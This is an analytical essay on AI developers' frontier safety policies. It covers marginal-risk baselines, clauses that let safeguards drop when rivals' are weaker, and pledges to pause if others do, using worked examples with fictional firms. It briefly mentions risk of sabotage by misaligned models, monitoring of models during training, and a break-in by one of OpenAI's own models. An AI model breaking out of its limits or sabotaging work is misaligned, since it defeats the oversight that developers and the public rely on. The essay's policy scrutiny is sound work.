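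*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a similar line between static historical standards and marginal assessments.

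Microsoft's 2025 framework uses a post-AI baseline. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft counts the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download, so the baseline rises whenever someone releases a better one. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' AI. Anthropic uses an earlier baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best models of 2023.

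A baseline of rivals' expected models is the most lenient of these and the hardest to check, because the company that benefits from the forecast also makes it. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If Alder and Birch each expect the other to release a dangerous model, each can count its own release as adding no risk. Both then release, even if neither would have done so alone.

There are still good reasons to measure differences. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. Catastrophes are so rare that their absolute probability is very hard to estimate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's estimates for a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. A trial that compares two groups of novices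 can produce a much narrower range, although it addresses a more limited question.

Other industries also compare risks, usually to hold a newcomer to a standard. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI developer that points to a reckless rival is instead using the comparison to excuse itself from a standard.

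### Comparing each release with the last

Suppose a developer, Alder, promises that no release will raise the total yearly risk by more than 0.05 percentage points over the level with existing models. The total starts at 0.1 percent, and Alder releases four models a year, using its full allowance each time. After five years and twenty releases, the total is 1.1 percent, eleven times the starting level, and Alder has never broken its promise. If a single release had raised the risk by the same one percentage point, the increase would have been twenty times the allowance.

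The best argument in *marginal risk is bs* is that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If several developers did this at once, total risk would rise even faster. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and report that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

Measuring from a fixed starting date would solve Alder's problem. If every release had to stay within 0.05 percentage points of the original 0.1 percent, the second model would already break the rule. The critic also suggested limiting how fast marginal risk may rise, but had not seen anyone propose this. Risk could still increase under such a limit, only more slowly.

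### Effects on rivals

The calculations so far hold the rivals' risks constant when Alder enters or leaves, but a strong new model changes what other companies do. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes several ways this happens. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation) or learn from leaked or inferred methods. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

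In the earlier example, five developers each had a separate risk of 2 percent. If Alder's release hurries the other four so that each one's risk rises to 2.5 percent, the total risk is 11.4 percent, compared with 7.8 percent without Alder. Alder's marginal risk is then about 3.7 points, twice the earlier figure, and half of it comes from the other companies' models.

A developer can also reduce the total risk. If Alder's research and example cut each rival's risk from 2 percent to 1.5, the total with Alder is 7.7 percent, slightly lower than without it. Another reader of the critical essay said, without endorsing the reasoning, that people who work on advanced AI justify it by believing that their marginal contribution improves the odds of a good future. The critic replied that the essay was aimed at the use of "marginal risk" as an institution, not at particular people's reasons for their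 work. But those people's justification relies on the same subtraction, with more consequences included, and on numbers that nobody has measured.

Anthropic is undecided about the overall effect of speeding up AI. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring about advanced AI before hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even faster. Anthropic calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings for direct risk, though they might well be larger than the direct risks.

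By August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best existing one and did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating others, that the model was dangerous, or that it was specialised for internal work. He also added to Anthropic's list of causes of acceleration that companies push harder when they are behind, as OpenAI seemed to be doing.

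### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a company that speeds up its rivals could have avoided some of the risk they pose.

Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats this candour as the key aim of the reports. The requirement addresses the misuse example, where five companies could each truthfully report a marginal contribution of zero and never mention the 10 percent.

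Anthropic has further duties if it finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution is small. It must then explain what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how those comparisons affected its assessment. It must also discuss any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

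The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

If Alder followed this procedure in the misuse example, it would have to admit to the 10 percent, compare its safeguards with Birch's, account for its lobbying and win two votes. It could then keep selling the same model. Anthropic sets no level of absolute risk at which a small marginal share is no longer a good enough reason to proceed. The policy also leaves room for argument about when "partly" becomes a "major role", and the executives who want to proceed may be the first to decide that question. The votes are on a report that appears every three to six months,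 not on each release, so a model could be in use before the trustees consider it.

### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic did not need the marginal argument in February. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because these risks were low and its position let it do useful work, such as developing safety methods that other companies could copy. It expected to rely more on the argument from benefits if the risks rose.

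The report defines absolute risk, unusually, as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This comes to 10 percent in the misuse example, where the marginal calculation gives zero, and 9.6 percent in the example of five separate risks, where a single developer's own risk is 2 percent. A company can't lower this figure by comparing itself with a worse rival. Anthropic stated that its sabotage rating held in both the marginal and absolute senses.

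Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered more capable models, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic still rated the most serious risks as low, but had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the report again covered both absolute and marginal risk, and again concluded that Anthropic's work passed a cost-benefit test. Neither account describes a decision that depended on rivals being just as dangerous, and Anthropic would not have needed to rely on that comparison while its risk ratings were still low.

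Mowshowitz saw some merit in the benefits Anthropic claimed but did not think the company could judge them objectively. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

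## Clauses that let safeguards be lowered when a rival's are weaker

An adjustment clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, which turns the argument about marginal risk into a rule. METR proposed an early form in 2023, Anthropic wrote two versions into its policy, and OpenAI adopted its own in April 2025. Over that time, the clauses came to cover more ordinary situations, and developers had to admit less to use them.

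### METR's escape clause

METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its first policy. A week after that policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain. It also warned that such policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. To address this, METR proposed writing some flexibility into the policies.

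METR's exception let a developer continue scaling (building more capable models) after its own policy called for a stop. The developer first had to believe that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also keep working with governments on immediate limits that applied to everyone, itself included. Even then, METR allowed the exception only "in some scenarios", which it did not list.

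The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. Few executives would want to make that statement, and METR expected developers to work harder on protective measures partly to avoid making it.

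METR left the decision to the developer and did not explain how adding another dangerous model would help. Perhaps the developer would use the model for defence, or keep enough influence to push for limits. The clause relaxed only the duty to pause, so a developer could invoke it and still keep all its existing filters and security controls.

### Anthropic's emergency clause and its footnote

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

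By version 2.2 the exception was a footnote with a much wider scope. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The 2023 version had justified the exception on the grounds that Anthropic's AI could help prevent a disaster, whereas the footnote justified it on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic's own models "would be small".

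Anthropic treated that small extra risk as a consequence of the rival's behaviour and did not require itself to check. This would be reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but much less so for accidents or loss of control. The footnote also set no minimum level of safeguards, so Anthropic's could in principle have ended up weaker than the rival's.

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had wanted the lobbying to come first. Anthropic attached the footnote to its rules for changing the policy. Under those rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's summary of the most notable changes in version 2.0 covers new thresholds, less frequent testing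 and new internal reports, but not the exception for rivals.

| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | What may change | What the developer must disclose or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Unacceptable risk from others' scaling, after other remedies have failed | The developer | It may continue scaling | Tell staff, board and authorities that its scaling is no longer safe; keep seeking limits on everyone |
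| Anthropic, version 1.0 | A clearly bad actor is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI helps in defence | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Substantial loosening of its restrictions | Make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Anthropic's executives and board, consulting the trust | Required safeguards, with no minimum | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own; press the US government to regulate |
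| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Required safeguards in that area, down to just above the rival's | Acknowledge the change publicly; share information showing that it is still more protective |

Suppose a careless company releases a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's 2023 exception would not apply, because the company is not a rogue state and does not want a catastrophe. METR's exception would apply only if the developer had tried everything else. Anthropic's later footnote could apply as soon as Anthropic judged the release a serious risk to the world, and OpenAI's clause could apply once OpenAI had checked that its conditions were met.

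### The trigger in OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly guarded model could raise the baseline risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI may then adjust its safeguards, but only "in that capability area", so a rival's weak safeguards on biology would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic's footnote did not limit adjustments to the same capability area.

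OpenAI does not define "comparable safeguards", and the trigger depends on whether the rival's model has crossed a threshold, not on whether it is as capable as OpenAI's. A rival's model that had only just reached the High threshold could therefore trigger the clause for an OpenAI model that was close to Critical and could do far more damage under equally weak safeguards.

Models with downloadable weights are a particular problem for these clauses. Anthropic warned in its policy that users could probably remove such a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which might make it impossible for an open release to pass the required tests. If so, almost any open model at the High level would lack safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Nobody can recall published weights, so the condition for lowering safeguards would stay met even if the developer became much more careful.

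OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development at the Critical level, and it is also unclear whether the clause would let OpenAI end that halt early because of a reckless rival. The clause covers rivals' Critical models but mentions only adjusting "the level of safeguards".

### The four conditions

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised that before adjusting anything the company would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". The framework itself requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that "such a scenario has occurred", which could mean confirming only what a rival did. If a rival offered a badly protected model to a few hundred trusted customers, OpenAI could confirm that the model had been released without comparable safeguards, although the danger to the public had barely changed.

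OpenAI does not need any outsider to agree with the finding. The clause does not name a decision-maker, so the decision would presumably follow OpenAI's usual process, going through the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment. This is a firmer commitment to public disclosure than METR's or Anthropic's, but OpenAI would not have to call the overall risk high, describe its own models as unsafe, name the rival or list the safeguards it was relaxing.

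The third condition is that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a weapon, and 900 of them will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, currently Birch's. Birch stops 90 percent of them, so 90 get help. The other 100 can use only Alder's model, which stops 99 percent, so one gets help. If Alder relaxes its safeguards to stop only 91 percent, nine of its 100 get help, and the total rises from 91 to 99.

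The total has risen about 9 percent, from 91 to 99, while the number getting through Alder's safeguards has risen ninefold. Alder decides whether 9 percent is "meaningful". If Birch stopped only half of its 900 attackers, the same change by Alder would raise the total by less than 2 percent, from 451 to 459. So the worse the rival's safeguards are, the easier this condition is to meet.

The condition can still prevent Alder from relaxing its safeguards, provided the risk is assessed honestly. Relaxing them would add a lot of risk if most dangerous users could reach only Alder's model, or if that model were much more capable than Birch's.

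### Which rival sets the floor?

The last condition is that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective. The announcement promises to keep them "at a level more protective" without specifying whether that means more protective than the careless rival's or than those of the industry as a whole. In the framework, OpenAI compares itself with "the other AI developer", and the only other developer in the clause is the one that failed to use comparable safeguards. If several rivals were careless, the wording would not prevent OpenAI from comparing itself with the least protective one.

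Suppose Alder's safeguards stop 99 percent of 1,000 attempts on its model, so ten get through. Its three rivals stop 98, 95 and 80 percent. The table shows how far Alder could lower its safeguards under different comparisons, ignoring the limit on overall risk.

| Alder must be more protective than | Lowest permitted level | Attempts getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival | Just above 98 percent | Just under 20 |
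| The average rival | Just above 91 percent | Just under 90 |
| The weakest rival | Just above 80 percent | Just under 200 |

If the weakest rival had not yet entered the market, the lowest permitted level in the last row would be just above 95 percent, with just under 50 attempts getting through. Its arrival allows about four times as many through, even though nobody else has changed anything. If the newcomer had published its weights and users had removed the safeguards, Alder would only have to be more protective than a model with no safeguards.

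The limit on overall risk ought to stop Alder well before that point, but it too becomes easier to satisfy as rivals get worse. The clause therefore offers the least protection in the situation it was written for. OpenAI could have avoided this by setting a minimum level of safeguards that applied whatever its rivals did.

Safeguards are also hard to compare on a single scale. Alder might have better misuse filters than Birch but worse protection against theft, and the clause gives no method for weighing one against the other. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim to be more protective, but it doesn't say with whom, and it sets no date for reviewing an adjustment. The word "keep" implies that OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards again if the rival's surpassed them, but not that it would have to return to its original standard.

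### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer uses them. For example, if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from Birch, the public gains less from Alder's excellent security.

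Google DeepMind's wording is more permissive than OpenAI's. It did not require the company to confirm that a particular rival had been careless, announce a change or remain safer than any other developer. An adjustment clause starts from safeguards that the developer has promised to use, whereas Google DeepMind left open whether it would adopt them at all.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test, and the comparisons with existing tools in Microsoft's and Amazon's 2025 frameworks, could make rivals' models matter earlier, when the developer assesses how dangerous its own model is. If a rival's release makes Alder's model look less dangerous by such a test, the model may never cross the threshold for stronger safeguards. Alder would then have no reduction in safeguards to announce. So a framework without an adjustment clause can still depend heavily on rivals, but less visibly.

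xAI's position is harder to pin down. It could take rivals into account in the judgement of acceptable risk that replaced its limit on dishonesty, without needing a special clause.

OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This second document has no provision for lowering safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both documents apply, so an adjustment under one would not automatically excuse OpenAI from the other. But OpenAI also decides how much risk is acceptable under the second document.

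### Is a clause better than no clause?

If a developer is going to lower its safeguards because of a rival, requiring it to meet conditions it published in advance and admit what it is doing is better for the public than letting it simply issue a new version of its framework. A company may also promise stricter safeguards if it knows it won't be bound by them when everyone else is reckless. These are good reasons to write down an exception, and they apply most strongly to METR's version, which would have embarrassed a developer that used it.

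These reasons apply less strongly to OpenAI's version, because an outsider would struggle to tell how much the company had changed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis of the 2025 text, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. If Alder has promised only "sufficient" safeguards, the public can't easily tell whether it is using its adjustment clause or has changed its mind about what is sufficient.

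Williams and colleagues' objection to using competitors as a baseline also applies here. The clause makes the public's safety depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier, and the developer that benefits from the comparison also makes it. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Anthropic used almost the same phrase in 2023 to justify a much stricter rule, which left rivals' models out of its baseline. OpenAI's requirement would stop it from becoming the worst developer, but would still let it lower its safeguards most of the way to the worst developer's level.

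### No announced use so far

No developer appears to have announced using an adjustment clause. In the best-documented decisions, developers strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it could have looked for a rival with weaker ones. OpenAI outlined extra safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and tightened its controls again in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level of capability.

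According to Constantin, the new monitoring in OpenAI's second round uses about 20 percent more computing power and is mandatory for reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. A company has an obvious reason to invoke an adjustment clause if its competitor doesn't carry a similar burden, so it counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour that it announced no such adjustment. But OpenAI was responding to a break-in by one of its own models, and it would have been awkward to argue for weaker safeguards then.

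The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that rivals' conduct has made no difference. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers rivals' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the clause's four conditions applies to that decision. The group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because Birch's model was already available, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary finding that the safeguards were sufficient, without an adjustment it had to acknowledge.

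Developers can also weaken a requirement without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, saying that the capabilities and threats in question did not warrant it. This may have been correct. Because its reason did not involve competitors, Anthropic did not need to invoke the footnote about rivals' weaker safeguards or make the admissions that came with it. Nine months later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including the footnote, which it had never announced using.

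OpenAI may drop its clause when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 and no longer suits the systems the company is building.

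## Commitments to match rivals' safeguards or to pause if rivals do

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. The old policy had a single set of requirements, with a footnote allowing an exception if rivals were reckless. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every frontier developer should do, and added three promises that depend on its competitors. Anthropic had amended the text four times by July 8, when version 3.4 took effect.

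### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic organises its plans around four dangerous capabilities. The table summarises what Anthropic intends to do about each one and what it recommends to the industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's plan, whatever rivals do | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
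| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make a similar argument that covers well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
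| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic does not attach a probability to a "strong argument", and it accepts that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough, perhaps under national regulation.

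Anthropic's plan falls further short of its recommendation as models become more dangerous. For known weapons and sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it makes no prediction. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. This is a relative standard, because a company can lead a careless industry and still be unsafe.

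The plan for automated research also consists mostly of work to do rather than a level of safety to reach. Anthropic could finish every project and still be unable to protect its model weights from a government determined to steal them. It details the plan in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it. By April, it had launched the security projects it called "moonshots" and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

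Anthropic described its old policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks acceptable. The new policy has no such sentence. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out its own plans.

The rewrite removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the requirement to show that the risks from such models' misaligned goals were acceptable. That requirement was close to taking effect. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so the public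 kept much of the analysis, but Anthropic no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

### The three promises about competitors

Anthropic's promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. Two of them cover only "highly capable" models, a threshold that Williams and Freund call "a very high bar". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

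Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. To meet the threshold, a developer would have to see roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

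| Situation | Evidence required | Promise | Will Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead: it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has done so |
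| General upleveling: a competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of the improvement, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic needs clear evidence before it must act as the leader, but it can stop once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The promise therefore commits Anthropic to using up its lead on safety, but not to falling behind.

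The promise to match careful competitors is more demanding, because Anthropic might have to hold back a model while others sold theirs. It is also stricter than OpenAI's adjustment clause in one respect, because Anthropic would compare itself with competitors that can all make a good case that they have contained the risk, whereas OpenAI compares itself with a developer that lacks comparable safeguards.

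General upleveling also applies to less capable models. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and hope other developers will copy it. However, the cost condition excludes some of the most important safeguards. If a rival protected its weights for $20 million, and the same protection would cost Anthropic $40 million because Anthropic's systems were larger, Anthropic would not have to try to match it.

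### Four cases

Suppose Alder has adopted Anthropic's policy word for word. It is about to finish a highly capable model but needs nine more months of work before it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its rivals are Birch and a third developer, Cedar.

**Alder is far ahead.** It has clear evidence that both rivals are more than a year behind, so it must delay. It finishes the nine months of work still in the lead. But if Cedar unexpectedly catches up after four months, Alder may conclude that its lead is no longer significant, which would end its duty as leader with less than half the work done.

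**Both rivals are close and careful.** Alder has strong evidence that Birch and Cedar can each show they have contained the risk. It must delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good, even if this takes the full nine months and its customers leave.

**Birch is careful, but Cedar is not.** Cedar is about to finish a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument for its safety. Neither of Alder's promises to delay applies. The first requires Alder to be clearly in the lead, which it is not. The second, to match its competitors, requires all of them to be careful, so it does not apply even though Birch has done everything Alder could ask of it. At most, Alder must make a significant effort to copy any of Birch's safeguards that are better than its own and no more expensive.

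**The model is dangerous but not "highly capable".** It can replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel biological weapon, but it can't automate AI research. Birch and Cedar have similar models, and both protect them well against hackers working for states. Alder must keep its existing protections and extend them to more uses. It does not have to delay until its security matches its rivals', because both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models.

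The case in which a rival is careless may well be the most common, because the promise to match applies only if every nearby competitor is careful. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of satisfying Alder, the promise applies 80 percent of the time with one nearby competitor, 51 percent with three and 33 percent with five. A law that bound all of them could improve those odds. But one capable developer that published nothing about its safeguards would be enough to release Alder from the promise, even if that developer was careful in private, because Alder would have no strong evidence of its care.

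In April, Anthropic added a sentence to the February version saying that it would "strongly consider pausing" to improve the safety of its models even where none of the promises applies. It explained that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. The sentence is a useful statement of intent, but an outsider can't distinguish a company that strongly considered pausing from one that barely thought about it. Anthropic's Risk Reports would at least provide some record of the decision, because they must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

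Anthropic uses the same rule for misuse and for loss of control, although a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse for the second.

### Pledges to stop if others stop

OpenAI made a promise that depended on a rival long before Anthropic did. In its charter of April 2018, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

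The promises in OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's appendix would complement each other. If Alder were ahead and had made Anthropic's promise, it would use its lead to make its model safe. If Birch were behind and had made OpenAI's, it would stop competing with Alder and help it. But Birch would first have to decide that Alder was safety-conscious and shared its values, and a company that has spent years competing with another has many reasons to decide otherwise. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its promise for any rival.

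Campaigners have asked for simpler pledges. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who was on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asked the company to commit to stopping its frontier development if the other leading developers did the same. A company that believes it can't risk stopping alone should find this easy to accept, since it would have to stop only if the others did too.

A pledge to pause only if rivals do may never lead to a pause. If five developers each promise to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep their word forever without anyone pausing. They would need to agree on a way to pause at the same time, such as a set date that becomes binding when the fifth company signs. Each would also need a way to check that the others had stopped.

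Heads of AI laboratories have more often explained why they can't slow down alone than promised to slow down together. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. On July 29, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that OpenAI had helped to word, which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories also accepted that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

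Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step. Any slowdown would come from the other two, which require cooperation from other companies and governments.

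Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both responded favourably to the essay. A favourable response does not commit either of them to delaying a model. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself, and observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Rivals might reasonably suspect that a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, and so be less willing to join one.

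For relative standards, the evaluators may be the most useful part of the plan. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about what happens inside other companies, and evaluators who worked inside all of them could supply some of that evidence.

By November, Amodei was calling for legislation that included speed limits on AI systems improving themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a fixed standard because it does not depend on what anyone else does. However, it would apply only if the company's leaders changed their minds about its founding belief. It also appears in a personal essay, and the policy has no equivalent.

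### Would stopping alone help anyone?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the rewrite in *Time* magazine. Mowshowitz's *A Matter of Trust* quotes him arguing that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped, it would probably lose its relevance as a company that understood the frontier. He also described a scenario in which others went ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". He denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

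Mowshowitz's best reply is that the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to pass a dangerous threshold, and the risk it adds need not be small. The old footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed such a threshold or was about to. He thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead at the time.

Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly in the lead, which Kaplan could cite in reply, but the promise applies only to highly capable models and only if no competitor is close behind. A developer two months ahead of a careless rival can therefore cross every threshold first without breaking the policy.

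Kaplan's claim about additional risk also applies better to misuse than to accidents, and it doesn't account for Anthropic's effect on its rivals' pace. He argues more convincingly that Anthropic can do useful safety work only while it has frontier models to study. That is a reason to stay near the frontier, but a company could do so while delaying some releases.

Kaplan also told *Time* that Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz objected that this amounted to promising to be as responsible as the least responsible major rival. This is slightly unfair, since Anthropic has also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else does. But he is right that, above that minimum, a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

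### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its commitment and pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which the company believed would leave it behind and unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment but use the footnote to go ahead anyway, which would encourage it to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it wouldn't follow.

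The argument shows that keeping the old text and ignoring it would have been worse, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic chose the best replacement. Under the new policy, Anthropic is still tempted to understate marginal risk, because it can still use an argument about marginal risk to justify going ahead. Requiring approval by the board and the trust improves on the footnote, but the executives still gain if the estimate is low.

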